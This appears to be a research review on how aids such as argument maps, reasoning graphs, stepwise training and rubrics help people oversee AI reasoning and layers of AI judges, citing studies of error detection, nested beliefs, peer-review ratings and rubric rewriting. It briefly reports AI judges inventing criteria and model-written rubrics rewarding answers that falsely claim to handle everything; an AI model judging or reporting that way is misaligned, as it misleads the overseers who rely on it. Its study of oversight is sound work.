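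In both cases, people preferred the format that worked worse for them, so a team that lets overseers choose their display, or chooses one by satisfaction survey, could end up with one that works worse. The benefit also depended on the reader, as Larkin and Simon would expect. With a map, participants who enjoy effortful thinking were less likely to follow a wrong argument but also more likely to reject a correct one.

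All these effects were measured in people who read finished maps drawn by a model and did not practise making their own. Making a map requires deciding what each sentence supports or attacks, which is already much of the work of judging an argument. Practice at this might also improve how people read arguments that come without a map. To test that, researchers would have to train one group and not another, then test both on plain text. Showing maps to overseers and teaching people to make them therefore need separate evidence, and the gains of 13 to 20 points are evidence only about the first.

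Software can also let people make part of a diagram themselves. In *Interactive Reasoning* (2025), people used Hippo, a system that displays a model's reasoning as a tree and lets them add, edit or regenerate parts of it. They rated Hippo 6.44 for making sense of the reasoning, against 5.19 for the ordinary display. These ratings are weak evidence that Hippo would help people catch more errors, because ratings matched performance poorly in Wang and colleagues' study.

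### Hunting for errors in a model's working

AI models often write out their reasoning before they answer, and several groups have asked whether people find mistakes in it more easily when it isn't presented as one dense block of text. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) gave 125 undergraduates ten solutions each to school mathematics problems. Nine of the ten solutions contained a planted error. The students had to decide whether each solution was correct and, if not, name the faulty step. Each student saw solutions in only one of four formats.

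| Format | Correct verdicts | Faulty step found | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 s |
| Interactive text, one step at a time | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 s |
| Lines of simple code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 s |
| Graph of linked steps | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 s |

The second column is better evidence than the first. A student who called every solution wrong without reading any would have scored 90 per cent in the first column, more than the graph group did, and part of the difference between formats could come from how readily people say "wrong". Naming the faulty step, which the second column measures, is much harder to do by luck, and the graph group led the plain-text group there by 19 points.

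The graph itself probably does not explain the improvement. All three interactive formats put the problem beside the solution, summarised the key quantities and gave each quantity its own colour. One of them was ordinary text in steps, and the three did not differ reliably from one another. Keeping the problem in view and splitting up the solution may explain most of the improvement. No two formats differed reliably in time. The statistics should be read with some caution, because Zhou and colleagues report the same overall test result for verdicts, faulty steps and time, which is very unlikely to be correct for all three.

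In *ReTrace* (2025), 18 people looked at three longer pieces of reasoning, one as raw text, one as a timeline and one as nested blocks. The two visual displays helped people describe the model's strategy, but not judge whether its answer was correct. Of 18 judgements in each format, 17 were right with text, 16 with the timeline and 17 with the blocks. The problems were easy, which left almost no room for improvement. There was no reliable difference in time between the formats, though 17 of the 18 people preferred a visual display. The designers also built a version with nodes and arrows but dropped it after a pilot with four experts, because in dense reasoning the crossing lines offered no advantage over reading from left to right or top to bottom.

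Crossing lines were also a problem for ReasonDiag, a system that Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026) tested with 16 people in *When the Chain Breaks*. It draws links between each step and the steps it relies on, and marks suspected errors in red. Participants rated it 6.25 out of 7 for locating errors, but one complained that with many links "it becomes impossible to tell which node connects to which". The study had no comparison group reading plain text, so we don't know whether anyone found more errors with ReasonDiag than they would have by reading.

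### When the drawing is wrong or incomplete

The same kind of map helped with verbal problems and hurt with visual ones. Wang and colleagues' explanation is that boxes and arrows suit a chain of logic but represent pictures poorly. Someone who reads in a box that the shapes rotate still has to check this against the picture while keeping the rest of the map in mind. People spent less time on these maps than on the text, which suggests that the tidy structure made them feel they understood, so they checked less.

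Another explanation is that the verbal and visual problems contained different kinds of errors. Before the main experiment, two people examined 60 maps that argued for wrong answers. Thirty drew a wrong conclusion from sound evidence, 26 contained false or invented evidence, and 10 left out a crucial constraint. Wrong conclusions were most common in the verbal problems and false evidence in the visual ones, and the main experiment used errors in similar proportions. A wrong conclusion is a bad link between two boxes, and maps show links best. False evidence is inside a box, and the map looks the same whether the evidence is true or false. The experiment does not distinguish between the two explanations, but under either one, a diagram helps when it shows the relation that the judge has to check.

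Omissions are harder to spot. If the map of the dispute above lacked its line about *x* + 1, both reasons for failing the answer would seem to face an unanswered objection, and an overseer who saw nothing odd on the map would probably let the answer stand. A paragraph with the same gap would mislead people too, but overseers use a map to see at a glance what has gone unanswered.

A diagram can also show relations that don't exist. On average, only 31 per cent of the steps that ReasonDiag flagged were real errors, and it missed about a fifth of the errors that human annotators had found. Its designers accepted many false alarms to miss fewer errors, and expected users to check each flag. But the display puts a red outline around every step that depends on a flagged one, so an early false alarm can make a long stretch of sound reasoning look suspect.

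In practice an AI model will usually draw the map, as GPT-5.4 did for Wang and colleagues. Their examiners found structural problems in only 5 of 180 maps, after several rounds of improving the instructions. But a well-structured map can still support a wrong answer, as the 60 did. Both ReTrace and ReasonDiag let users go from any part of the diagram to the original wording, so users can spot a box that misstates its source, but not a sentence that the map leaves out. To find omissions, an overseer can cross off each sentence of the original that appears on the map, then read what remains.

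## Do aids let people track more levels of thoughts about thoughts?

Notes and diagrams can make a dispute easier to follow, but there may still be a limit to how many layers of it a person can follow. Psychologists have looked for such a limit mostly by asking about beliefs. "Gran thinks the picture is in the study" has one level, "Dad thinks Gran thinks the picture is in the study" has two, and each further mind adds another. Wilson, Hruby and colleagues (2023), in *Is recursive "mindreading" really an exception to limitations on recursive thinking?*, re-examined the tests behind the common claim that most adults can follow four or five levels and a sizeable minority six to eight. They found that people could pass many of these tests without following the whole chain. If people could follow as many levels as claimed, they would hardly need help to keep track of a judgement about a judgement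 about a judgement.

### Passing with half the chain

In a typical test, people read a short story about several characters, then judge statements about what one character thinks another thinks. *Does reading words help you to read minds?* (Jones, Trott and Bergen, 2024) describes a 1998 experiment in which accuracy fell from 85 per cent at four levels to below 50 per cent at five. Accuracy on control questions stayed above 90 per cent up to six levels, so people hadn't simply forgotten the story. Later versions of the test produced higher estimates.

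One of the stories is about four people waiting for a job interview. Gavin boasts about his experience and laughs at Sophie, and the other three think he is rude. For one level-5 question, readers must work out what Gavin knows that Peter understands that Fiona supposes that Gavin knows that Sophie thinks. The right answer, that Gavin should be less condescending, is also what Sophie thinks, so a reader can get it right by ignoring everyone before Sophie in the chain.

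Wilson and colleagues call it *partial-chain* reasoning when a person starts at one end of the chain and stops before reaching the other. They worked through a nine-level true-or-false question from an earlier study and found that 14 of its 16 partial chains led to the same answer as the full chain. More than half of the questions in two of the main studies had similar problems.

They therefore wrote new stories in which the characters know different things. In one, Peter leaves a drawing in a box in the garden while his sister Mary, their parents and Gran are there. He goes indoors, and Mary hides the drawing behind a bush as the adults watch. The wind blows it under the car, which the adults see but Mary doesn't. Mum goes in to answer the door. Dad then tells Mary to put the drawing in the kitchen, but on the way Gran tells her to put it in the study instead. Mary leaves it in the living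 room with Peter's help, and Peter later moves it to his bedroom and tells Mum.

The question is where Peter thinks Mary thinks Mum thinks Dad thinks Gran thinks the picture is. The answer is the little box, because Peter doesn't know about anything that the other four saw after he left. Someone who considers only Gran will say the study, someone who considers Dad and Gran will say the kitchen, and so on. A wrong answer therefore shows roughly how many levels the person tracked. However, two of the new question's eight partial chains still lead to the box, so a person can answer correctly without tracking every level.

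In the first experiment, 66 people answered one level-5 question about each of two old stories and two new ones, choosing from seven answers. They could reread the story while answering. They got 80 per cent right on the old stories and 17 per cent on the new ones. Guessing would give 14 per cent. Offering some of them a four-dollar bonus for a perfect score made no reliable difference.

The new stories had five characters instead of four, one was much longer than the old stories, and everyone read the new ones last. These differences could explain some of the drop. But the garden story was about as long as the old ones, and only 7 of 30 people got it right when Wilson and colleagues gave the new stories alone to another group.

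O'Grady, Kliesch and colleagues (2015), however, concluded in *The ease and extent of recursive mindreading, across implicit and explicit tasks* that people can follow at least seven levels. Jones and colleagues repeated that experiment with 117 students who read the stories as text. They did better than chance at all seven levels. They got about 85 per cent right when they chose between two continuations of a story, and 81 per cent when they saw one continuation and judged whether it fitted. With only one continuation, they could not get the answer by comparing two sentences and spotting the word that differed.

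This rules out one shortcut, but people could still have answered by following only part of the chain, because Jones and colleagues used O'Grady's stories, and O'Grady's study was one of the two that Wilson and colleagues criticised. The results can therefore all be correct. People answer most questions of the older kind correctly at seven levels, but most people fail at five levels when following only part of the chain leads to a different answer. The second finding is the better guide to how many levels people follow. Jones and colleagues also excluded nine students who had taken notes, so their results don't show whether notes would have helped.

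### Sixty-four possibilities

Wilson and colleagues give a formula for how quickly the possibilities multiply. If there are *A* people, *L* places where something might be, and *R* levels, the number of possible chains of thought is

*A*·*L*·(*A*·*L* − *L*)^(*R* − 1).

At the first level, any of the *A* people can think of any of the *L* places, which gives *A*·*L* possibilities. Each further level adds someone other than the last person, again with *L* places to choose from, which multiplies the total by (*A* − 1)·*L*. In a game of hide-and-seek with two players and two hiding places, the first level has 2 × 2 = 4 possibilities and each further level doubles the total, so five levels give 4 × 2⁴ = 64.

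For the garden story, which has five characters and seven places, the same formula gives 35 × 28⁴, or about 21.5 million possibilities. People don't go through them all, and they don't need to, because the question is about one chain and has seven answer options. So although the formula gives good reason to doubt that people hold the whole set of possibilities in their heads, it is a poor measure of how hard a question is for someone with a good method.

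### Money, time and a sequence of questions

In Wilson and colleagues' second experiment, thirty people got the new stories without support and answered 15 per cent of the level-5 questions correctly. Another thirty got several kinds of support at once and answered 45 per cent correctly.

The supported group could earn a ten-pound bonus for answering everything correctly. They read that the questions were like complicated puzzles, and that they should be methodical, take their time and keep referring back to the story. They also did a practice story with questions at one and two levels. Then, for each new story, they worked up to the level-5 question, starting with the last person in the chain. They first said where Gran thinks the picture is, then where Dad thinks Gran thinks it is, then where Mum thinks Dad thinks Gran thinks it is, and so on until they reached Peter. Nobody told them whether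 their answers were right.

The instructions also said that they could use pen and paper, but Wilson and colleagues don't report how many people did, or whether those people did better. So the experiment isn't evidence that writing things down helps with nested beliefs. Everyone in the supported group got the bonus, the extra time and the sequence of questions, so we can't credit any one of those either.

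The improvement also differed between the two stories. People with support got the garden story right 19 times out of 30, against 7 without it. On the other story, about a stolen prawn cocktail, they were right 8 times out of 30, against 2, and 8 is not reliably better than guessing. Some of the improvement could have come from elimination, because each of the five questions had a different answer. Someone who suspected this and had answered the first four correctly would have had only three options left for the last question. Wilson and colleagues think this was difficult to exploit, since nobody had told participants that the answers differed.

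The answers don't build on one another as they did in the dispute about step 3, although the sequence of questions looks like segmentation. In the garden story, knowing that Gran thinks the picture is in the study doesn't help people work out where Dad thinks Gran thinks it is. For each question, they have to start again from the story and consider one more person's thoughts. So it is perhaps unsurprising that accuracy still fell as the number of levels increased.

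A different kind of record would make the story much easier:

| Where the picture goes | Who knows about it together |
|---|---|
| Little box | Peter, Mary, Mum, Dad, Gran |
| Behind a bush | Mary, Mum, Dad, Gran |
| Under the car | Mum, Dad, Gran |
| Kitchen (Dad's suggestion) | Mary, Dad, Gran |
| Study (Gran's suggestion) | Mary, Gran |
| Living room | Peter, Mary |
| Bedroom | Peter, Mum |

To answer any of the five questions, you find the lowest row that contains everyone the question names. For Dad and Gran, that row is the kitchen. For all five people, it can only be the little box, so the level-5 question becomes the easiest.

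Making the list takes some care. Mary later hears from Dad that the picture blew under the car, but not that Mum saw it happen, so she doesn't belong in the third row. The method works for this story because people in it are wrong only about things they missed. If Dad lied to Gran, or Mary wrongly believed that Mum had been looking the other way, the order of the names would matter and the list would not be enough. Wilson and colleagues suggest that spreadsheets and other written aids could help people track more levels, but they didn't test any.

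### A game solved from the end

Experiments with games are more informative about individual aids. Verbrugge, Meijering and colleagues (2018), in *Stepwise training supports strategic second-order theory of mind in turn-taking games*, had 93 psychology students play against a computer. A game has four cells, each worth some points to the student and some to the computer. This is one of the games they used:

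| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points for the student | 3 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Points for the computer | 2 | 3 | 4 | 1 |

The game starts in A, where the student decides whether to stop or move on to B. In B the computer decides whether to stop or move on to C, and in C the student decides whether to stop or move on to D. Both get the points in the cell where the game ends. Each plays to get as many points as possible, regardless of how many the other gets.

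The reliable way to solve the game is to start at the end. In C, the student would move on to D, because 2 points are better than 1. So if the computer moves on from B, it will end up in D with 1 point. It gets 3 points if it stops in B, so it will stop there. The student gets 4 points in B but only 3 in A, so the student should move on from A.

This takes two levels, since the student has to consider what the computer expects the student to do. A student who considers only the computer's points will see that it gets 4 points in C and only 3 in B. This student will expect the computer to move on, and so will stop in A with 3 points. Verbrugge and colleagues chose their test games so that this partial chain leads to a wrong decision.

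Unlike in the questions about Gran, each step here produces a result that the next one uses. After working out that C leads to D, one can cross out C and forget about it. Verbrugge and colleagues point out that someone who knows this method can apply it without thinking about anybody's mind, although discovering it requires such thinking. Few people discover it. In an earlier experiment with the same kind of game, eye movements suggested that players start from the first cell and go back when they run into trouble. After the 2018 experiment, two students reported finding a time-saving "neat trick", which turned out to be solving the game backwards.

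### Training, prompts and a marble run

Verbrugge and colleagues tested three aids in a two-by-two-by-two design. For each aid, students got either the aid or its alternative, which made eight groups of 10 to 13 students.

The first aid was stepwise training. Half the students practised on 4 games with one decision, then 8 with two decisions, then 8 with three decisions that required thinking about what the computer expected them to do. The other half practised on 24 games with three decisions that they could solve by considering only what the computer wanted. After a mistake in training, an arrow pointed to the best cell the student could have reached, and the student had to explain why it was best.

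Everyone then played 64 test games in two blocks. In the first block, half the students got prompts to predict the computer's move before making their own. Nobody got prompts in the second block.

The last aid was a more intuitive display, which replaced the grid of numbers for some students. It showed a marble about to roll through a set of trapdoors towards bins with lighter or darker marbles. Each trapdoor's colour showed who controlled it. The games were otherwise the same.

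Stepwise training clearly improved the students' decisions. Prompts also helped, mainly in the block where students got them. The display made no significant difference, which surprised Verbrugge and colleagues, particularly because several students had told them it was insightful. As with argument maps, people's enthusiasm for a display was a poor guide to whether it helped. The marble run shows clearly who decides at each point, but the student still has to work out what the computer expects, much as people did with Bauer and Johnson-Laird's icons. But with 43 students in one condition and 50 in the other, the experiment could have missed a small benefit.

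According to the abstract of the 2018 paper, stepwise training, "but not the other two scaffolds", improved decisions. Yet the results section reports a significant overall effect of prompts, one of those two scaffolds, which was larger in the first block than in the second. The abstract is reasonable if the aim is to teach people something that lasts. For oversight, the results section is more relevant, because a team can leave a prompt on the form for as long as people use it.

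Meijering, van Rijn and colleagues, in *I Do Know What You Think I Think*, report an earlier experiment with 95 students and give the percentages of correct decisions:

| Aid | With it | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Stepwise training | 89.8% | 80% |
| Prompts | 88.7% | 81.1% |

Students who had both aids were right 92 per cent of the time. The advantage of prompts shrank in the second block, mostly because students without prompts improved with practice, so prompts seem to help people reach a level sooner that many would reach anyway. The design is almost identical to the 2018 experiment's, including the 16 games and the two blocks, and neither paper mentions the other set of students, so it would be unwise to count them as independent confirmations.

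The benefit of stepwise training also has more than one possible explanation. The comparison group practised only on games where the shorter chain was enough, so they may have learned a bad habit. Meijering and colleagues think they did, and that they had to unlearn it during the test. Some of the ten-point difference may therefore come from the comparison group's training making them worse at the test. Verbrugge and colleagues also took the last eight games of the stepwise training from the same set of 16 that they used in the test, so only the stepwise group had practised on the kind of game being tested. Testing whether the steps themselves matter would require a third group that practised on twenty of the hard games from the start.

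Both aids also came with feedback on whether each decision was right, and students with prompts also learned whether each prediction was right. The feedback probably matters, as it did in Ngai and Gilbert's memory training. People who judge AI judges seldom learn the right answer, but a team could supply it during training by using old disputes that experts have since settled. Training could start with cases that have one verdict and move on to cases where a second judge criticises the first. It should include cases early on where the second judge's objection changes the right answer, so that trainees don't learn to ignore such objections.

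### How deep sentences go

Some people look to language for a natural limit on nesting. Karlsson (2007), in *Constraints on multiple center-embedding of clauses*, analysed 119 real sentences from seven European languages in which a clause interrupts another clause that interrupts a third, as in the earlier example about the boy, the girl and the man. The deepest written examples had three levels, and Karlsson found practically no multiple nesting of this kind in speech. Wilson and colleagues cite this work as evidence for a limit of two levels.

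The history of deeply nested sentences is only weak evidence that a written page helps people track another level. Karlsson notes that these sentences emerged with written language, in authors such as Aristotle and Cicero, and a reader can go back over a page but not over a spoken sentence. But writers also have more time than speakers and follow different fashions. How deeply people usually nest clauses is also different from how deeply they can. For example, good writers avoid deeply nested sentences even when their readers could decipher them.

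The limit also depends on the kind of nesting. In "she thinks that he thinks that it is raining", each new clause comes at the end, so it doesn't interrupt another clause. *Multiple final embedding of clauses* reports that people avoid going beyond three levels of this kind in simple styles and five in complex ones, and that each level is about one-seventh as common as the one before.

Even these limits may partly depend on how much text one searches. In *On the Distribution of Deep Clausal Embeddings*, Blasi, Cotterell and colleagues (2019) used software to analyse news and Wikipedia text in 17 languages and found no sharp limit on nesting depth. Deep nesting was rare, but they found no clear bias against it after accounting for the number of clauses in a sentence. Their software didn't distinguish clauses nested in the middle of a sentence from those at the end, and a few of the deepest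 examples came from garbled text such as tables.

Levinson (2013), in *Recursion in pragmatics*, reports much deeper nesting in dialogue than in sentences. People can answer a question with a question, and that one with another, then work back to the first. If so, the limit on nesting in sentences doesn't come from a general inability to handle nesting. Nesting may be easier in dialogue because each speaker has to deal with only the latest question, and answering it closes that layer for good.

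### Following a belief and judging a verdict

None of these numbers measures how many layers of AI judges a person can oversee. In the story tests, participants have to say what a character believes, whether or not the belief is true. For example, Gran thinks the picture is in the study even though it is in Peter's bedroom. An overseer, however, has to decide whether an evaluator is right, which usually depends on facts outside the chain.

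The overseer's task is easier in one respect, because AI judges write their verdicts down, whereas readers of the garden story have to infer every belief from who was standing where. If the second judge misrepresents the first, the overseer can compare the two texts. A good record therefore removes most of what makes level-5 questions so hard.

A model could also do the tracking. *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks* (2026) found that GPT-4, now an old model, did better than adults on questions with six levels.

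The games offer some direct evidence that people can follow a chain correctly and still decide badly. In the block with prompts, students' decisions did not match their predictions in about one game in eight. Some predicted the computer's move correctly but then made the wrong move themselves, while others predicted it wrongly but made the right move. In about two thirds of these cases, they stopped in the first cell, where they were sure of 3 points, so many may not have trusted their predictions enough to risk points. Overseers might similarly conclude that the second judge's objection is sound but still side with the first judge because that feels safer. A form with separate fields for the finding about the objection and the final verdict would at least make the mismatch visible.

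Overseers can do well on a test while following only part of the chain of judgments. Suppose a team measures how well people handle a second judge's criticism of a first, using cases in which the second judge is nearly always right. Someone who always agrees with the second judge will score almost perfectly without reading what the first one said. If the first judge is nearly always right, ignoring the second works just as well. A fair test needs cases where each of these shortcuts leads to a wrong verdict, and where a correct verdict on the original answer isn't enough to settle which judge reasoned correctly. Otherwise the team may conclude that its overseers can manage three layers when they are only looking at one.

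## Do rubrics make people more reliable judges of other evaluators?

Asking overseers a separate question about each layer can stop them from looking at only one. A rubric splits the judgement into questions that are set in advance and can be answered one at a time, and gives a rule for combining the answers.

In the dispute about step 3, the second judge objected that *x* cannot be zero because step 1 takes the logarithm of *x*. A rubric for judging this objection could have three questions. Does the objection describe the first judge's verdict correctly? Is its claim about step 1 true? If so, does that claim answer the first judge's reason? The objection would succeed only if all three answers were yes. Step 1 actually takes the logarithm of *x* + 1, so the second answer is no and the objection fails, however persuasive it sounds.

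Adding up the answers would instead give the objection partial credit for being accurate about the first judge. AMSTAR 2, a checklist for judging systematic reviews, avoids this problem. A systematic review collects and assesses the studies on a question, so anyone who rates one is judging an evaluator. *Development of AMSTAR* (Shea, Grimshaw and colleagues, 2007) describes how the original version was built from a pool of 37 items, many from earlier tools. AMSTAR 2, published in 2017, has 16 items, seven of them critical. One critical flaw limits confidence in the review to "low", and two or more make it "critically low", however good the rest of the review is.

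### Agreement beyond chance

Researchers usually test a rubric by having two people apply it to the same material and counting how often they agree. The raw count can mislead. Suppose two overseers each read 100 objections, and each calls 80 of them sound and 20 unsound. They agree on 80 objections, of which both call 70 sound and 10 unsound. If they had handed out the same numbers of verdicts at random, they would both have said "sound" about 64 times (0.8 × 0.8) and "unsound" about 4 times (0.2 × 0.2), and so agreed on 68. *Cohen's kappa* is the share of the possible improvement over chance that they achieved:

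κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.80 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68) = 0.375.

If each judge had called half the objections sound, chance agreement would have been 50 per cent, and the same 80 per cent agreement would have given a kappa of 0.6. By a common convention, values from 0.41 to 0.60 are "moderate" and values from 0.61 to 0.80 are "substantial". Kappa doesn't measure whether the verdicts are correct.

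### Rating the reviewers at a conference

Scientists judge evaluators when they rate peer reviews, which are other researchers' assessments of a paper. For *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews* (2023), Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues had 7,740 people rate reviews of papers submitted to NeurIPS 2022, a leading machine-learning conference. The raters were the papers' authors, fellow reviewers, the senior reviewers who oversee the reviewers, and outside reviewers with relevant expertise. They gave each review an overall score from 1 to 7 and rated how far they agreed that it showed an understanding of the paper, covered everything required, supported its claims and was constructive.

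Goldberg and colleagues measured disagreement by taking pairs of reviews that the same two people had rated and counting how often those people ranked them in opposite orders. Excluding ties, this happened in 28 to 32 per cent of cases, compared with 50 per cent for random scores. By the formula above, chance-corrected agreement was about 0.4. Reviewers of NeurIPS 2016 papers disagreed 25 to 30 per cent of the time on the same measure, so people were about as inconsistent in judging reviews as in judging papers. The people judging reviews also disagreed about as much on the four specific criteria as on the overall score.

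People also varied in how they combined the criteria into an overall score. Goldberg and colleagues estimated the rule that best converted people's answers on the four criteria into their overall scores, and the actual scores differed from the rule's by about 0.45 points on average. Calculating overall scores with a fixed rule would remove this variation, but the scores could still be wrong.

They also ran a randomised trial of whether adding useless text to a review raises its score. They padded ten reviews from an average of 268 words to 755, for example by repeating the summary and copying in the paper's abstract. Then 458 outside reviewers each rated one review, either original or padded. Padding raised the average overall score from 3.73 to 4.29. It also raised the scores on all four criteria. Coverage rose most, by 0.83 points on a five-point scale. A padded review does mention more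 things, so someone who judges coverage by the amount of text will overrate it.

The criteria also didn't stop authors from favouring reviews that served their interests. Goldberg and colleagues compared reviews of the same paper that were similar in length and that other people considered about equally good. Authors rated the reviews that recommended acceptance 1.4 points higher than those that recommended rejection, and rated the reviewers' understanding of the paper 1.1 points higher. Scoring each criterion separately does little to reduce a bias that affects all of them.

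Everyone in the study used the same form, so the study can't show whether people without criteria would have disagreed more or been more easily misled by padding.

### What journals found

Medical journals have long used the Review Quality Instrument (RQI), which has seven questions about particular aspects of a review and an eighth about its overall quality. Editors answer each on a scale from 1 to 5. In *Tools used to assess the quality of peer review reports*, Superchi, González and colleagues (2019) examined the RQI and 23 other tools. None included a definition of quality, and two thirds had no instructions for scoring.

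Two other studies give an idea of how well editors agree. In *Effectiveness of the researcher-led "Peerspectives" peer review training course on review quality*, Rohmann, Wülk and colleagues (2026) had doctoral students review manuscripts before and after a course. Two editors of *The BMJ* rated each review using only the RQI's overall question. In *Development and Validation of a Scoring Rubric for Editorial Evaluation*, Love, Messman and colleagues wrote a rubric that describes what earns a review each score from 1 to 5. A senior editor and one of three associate editors independently applied it to 90 reviews.

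| Tool | Agreement between raters | Comparison without criteria |
|---|---|---|
| RQI, version 3.2 | Weighted kappa 0.83 | None reported |
| RQI, version 4, seven separate questions | Weighted kappa 0.38 to 0.67 | None reported |
| RQI, overall question only | Weighted kappa about 0.5 | Is itself close to an unstructured rating |
| Love and colleagues' rubric | Same score for 38% of reviews; intraclass correlation 0.795 | None, as only one editor per review had used the old scale |

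Weighted kappa penalizes large disagreements more than small ones. An intraclass correlation is, roughly, the share of the variation in scores due to real differences between the things rated. The 0.795 applies to the average of two editors' scores. The usual conversion gives about 0.66 for one editor, which is more relevant to a team that can assign only one rater per case.

Superchi and colleagues also list intraclass correlations of 0.44 or less for a single five-point rating without criteria. The 0.44 isn't comparable to the RQI's 0.83, because it measures how similar the ratings of one reviewer's various reviews were, not whether two editors agree on the same review. The *BMJ* editors are a better comparison. With a single overall question, they agreed about as well as the two editors who answered the seven separate questions of version 4. This comparison is rough, because different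 editors rated different reviews and the *BMJ* editors use the overall question routinely, but it gives no sign that separate questions increase agreement much.

Evidence from health care, where doctors assess one another's work, is similar. *An instrument for quality assurance in work capacity evaluation* notes that standard questions and predefined criteria should make such assessments reliable, but studies have hardly confirmed this. It cites an average weighted kappa of 0.31 from one meta-analysis and values from 0.32 to 0.70 from another review.

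Some trials compared reviewers with and without a checklist, although these reviewers were judging papers rather than other evaluators. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* combines two such studies, with 152 manuscripts in total. The final papers were 0.19 standard deviations better when reviewers had a reporting checklist, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from −0.22 to 0.61, which is compatible with either a useful benefit or a slight harm.

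Even if raters agreed perfectly on a review's RQI score, the score would not show whether the review was accurate. For example, a reviewer gets the top score on the originality question for discussing the paper's originality extensively, with references. *A structured, journal-led peer-review mentoring program enhances peer review training* points out that the RQI measures whether a review addresses a topic, not whether what it says is accurate. A reviewer who discusses the methods at length but misunderstands them can score well.

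To test accuracy, researchers need material with a known answer. Goldberg and colleagues describe an earlier study in which researchers sent reviewers a fictitious manuscript with planted flaws, and editors then rated the reviews. The ratings correlated somewhat with the number of flaws each reviewer had found. Researchers could run a similar test for AI judges by planting errors in answers and checking whether overseers prefer the judge that found them.

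### Good rubrics, bad rubrics and AI outputs

There is direct evidence that the quality of a rubric affects accuracy in judging AI outputs. In *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) collected 1,147 pairs of AI answers in which people had already marked one as better. They chose difficult pairs, such as those in which the worse answer was longer or better formatted. Experts wrote two to ten yes-or-no criteria for each task without seeing the answers.

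Two annotators then judged which answer was better in each of 100 randomly sampled pairs. They were right in 92 per cent of cases with the experts' rubrics and 61 per cent with rubrics that Google's Gemini model had written. Guessing would give 50 per cent.

The difference is too large to be explained by the choice of 100 pairs, since sampling error is about ten points either way for the lower figure and five for the higher. But there were only two annotators, and both worked with both kinds of rubric, so they may have remembered some pairs. They never worked without a rubric, so we can't tell whether the generated rubrics helped them a little or misled them. A judgement counted as right if it matched an earlier human preference, which the experts who wrote the rubrics may have been likely to share. The annotators were also comparing answers rather than judging evaluators, so the result applies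 to judging evaluators only by analogy.

Zhang and colleagues tested AI judges with and without rubrics. Gemini 3 Flash was right 56.4 per cent of the time without a rubric, 58.0 per cent with rubrics it wrote itself and 85.3 per cent with the experts' rubrics. The six other models they tested, all now superseded, also improved much more with the experts' rubrics than with their own. Newer models may write better rubrics.

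One reason for the gap is that the generated rubrics often left out the fault that mattered. In one task, a user wanted code to translate every query from one database language to another, which isn't feasible. The experts' rubric rewarded an answer that admitted this and handled a limited set of queries. The generated rubric listed programming details, and anyone who followed it would prefer an answer that falsely claimed to handle everything. Another user wanted to know what 120,000 would grow to in 30 years but gave no interest rate. The generated rubric rewarded correct arithmetic at an invented rate of 3 per cent over an answer that asked for the missing rate.

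People also leave things out of rubrics. Of the 18 tools with several items that Superchi and colleagues examined, 11 covered how detailed a review was, but only one covered whether the reviewer commented on the statistics. The other 17 don't prompt an editor to notice that a reviewer ignored a serious statistical error.

Mechanical scoring causes mistakes even when the rubric lists the right criteria. One task in *RubricBench* required a screenplay about a real National Football League quarterback. An AI judge correctly noted that both answers failed this requirement, but it treated the requirement as just one point out of five and picked the answer that met the other four criteria. AMSTAR 2's critical items would prevent this. In another case, both answers met every criterion, so the judge made up a new one to break the tie. A rubric therefore needs instructions for ties and for cases where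 every option fails, and people would need them as much as AI judges do.

### How agreement can rise without accuracy

Vague items are another problem because people can interpret them differently. For example, raters may differ on what counts as "adequate" follow-up in a study. An item such as "Were confounders identified and controlled for?" contains two questions about confounders (other factors that could explain a result), and a rater may answer only one. Clearer wording should help, but it can also lead raters to agree on the wrong interpretation.

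Suppose a rubric for news summaries has the item "covers the important points". One judge takes this to mean the main events, as the experts do, while another takes it to mean every figure in the article. If the two judges reach the same verdict on 60 of 100 summaries, the first is right about all 100 and the second is right about 60.

| Wording of the item | Judges agree on | First judge right about | Second judge right about |
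|---|---|---|---|
| "Important points" | 60 | 100 | 60 |
| "Every figure" | 100 | 60 | 60 |
| "The main events" | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Both rewrites produce perfect agreement, so the team can't use agreement to decide which one to keep. With the bad rewrite, agreement rises by 40 points while the first judge gets much worse.

In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim tested this kind of rewriting in October 2026 with five AI judges from three companies. They split each rubric into clauses and found the ones the judges disagreed on most. Claude Opus 5.5, one of the five judges, then rewrote these clauses without seeing any human ratings. As a control, it rewrote an equal number of other clauses in the same way.

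For a set of news summaries, the judges' agreement rose from 0.58 to 0.65 on Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure that works for more than two raters. Rewriting the other clauses produced almost no increase, so disagreement was a good guide to which clauses were ambiguous. But the judges' agreement with expert ratings of the summaries didn't detectably change. The estimated change was −0.007 (confidence interval −0.037 to 0.021) on a scale where 1 means the same ranking. On medical conversations and on general dialogue, neither kind of agreement improved enough to meet the criteria Han and Kim set in advance.

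Han and Kim's explanation is that disagreement between judges doesn't show which interpretation the experts had in mind. Three of the five judges, including the one that rewrote the clauses, also came from Anthropic, so they may have tended to read the new wording the same way. The experts' ratings are only a stand-in for accuracy, but they are independent of the judges. Han and Kim suggest using disagreement to find the ambiguous clauses, then using a small set of human ratings or the original instructions to decide what those clauses should mean.

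### Repairing a checklist

van der Kuil, Messina Coimbra and colleagues (2026), in *Using Human-LLM Disagreement to Improve Checklist-Based Quality Appraisal*, did have human answers to guide the repairs. They worked with a 21-item checklist for how fully researchers report a certain kind of statistical analysis. Five AI models applied it to 38 studies of post-traumatic stress disorder that experts had already rated, and the researchers looked for items on which the models and the experts disagreed.

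One item was whether a study reported the size of each group for all the statistical models it tested. The AI models often marked this yes after finding the sizes for some of the statistical models, whereas the experts marked it no unless the reporting was complete. The revised checklist has one item about the final statistical model and another about all those tested. It also gives examples of what counts for an item about the distribution of the data. On the same 38 studies, agreement among the five AI models and the human rater rose from 0.41 to 0.60 on Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters.

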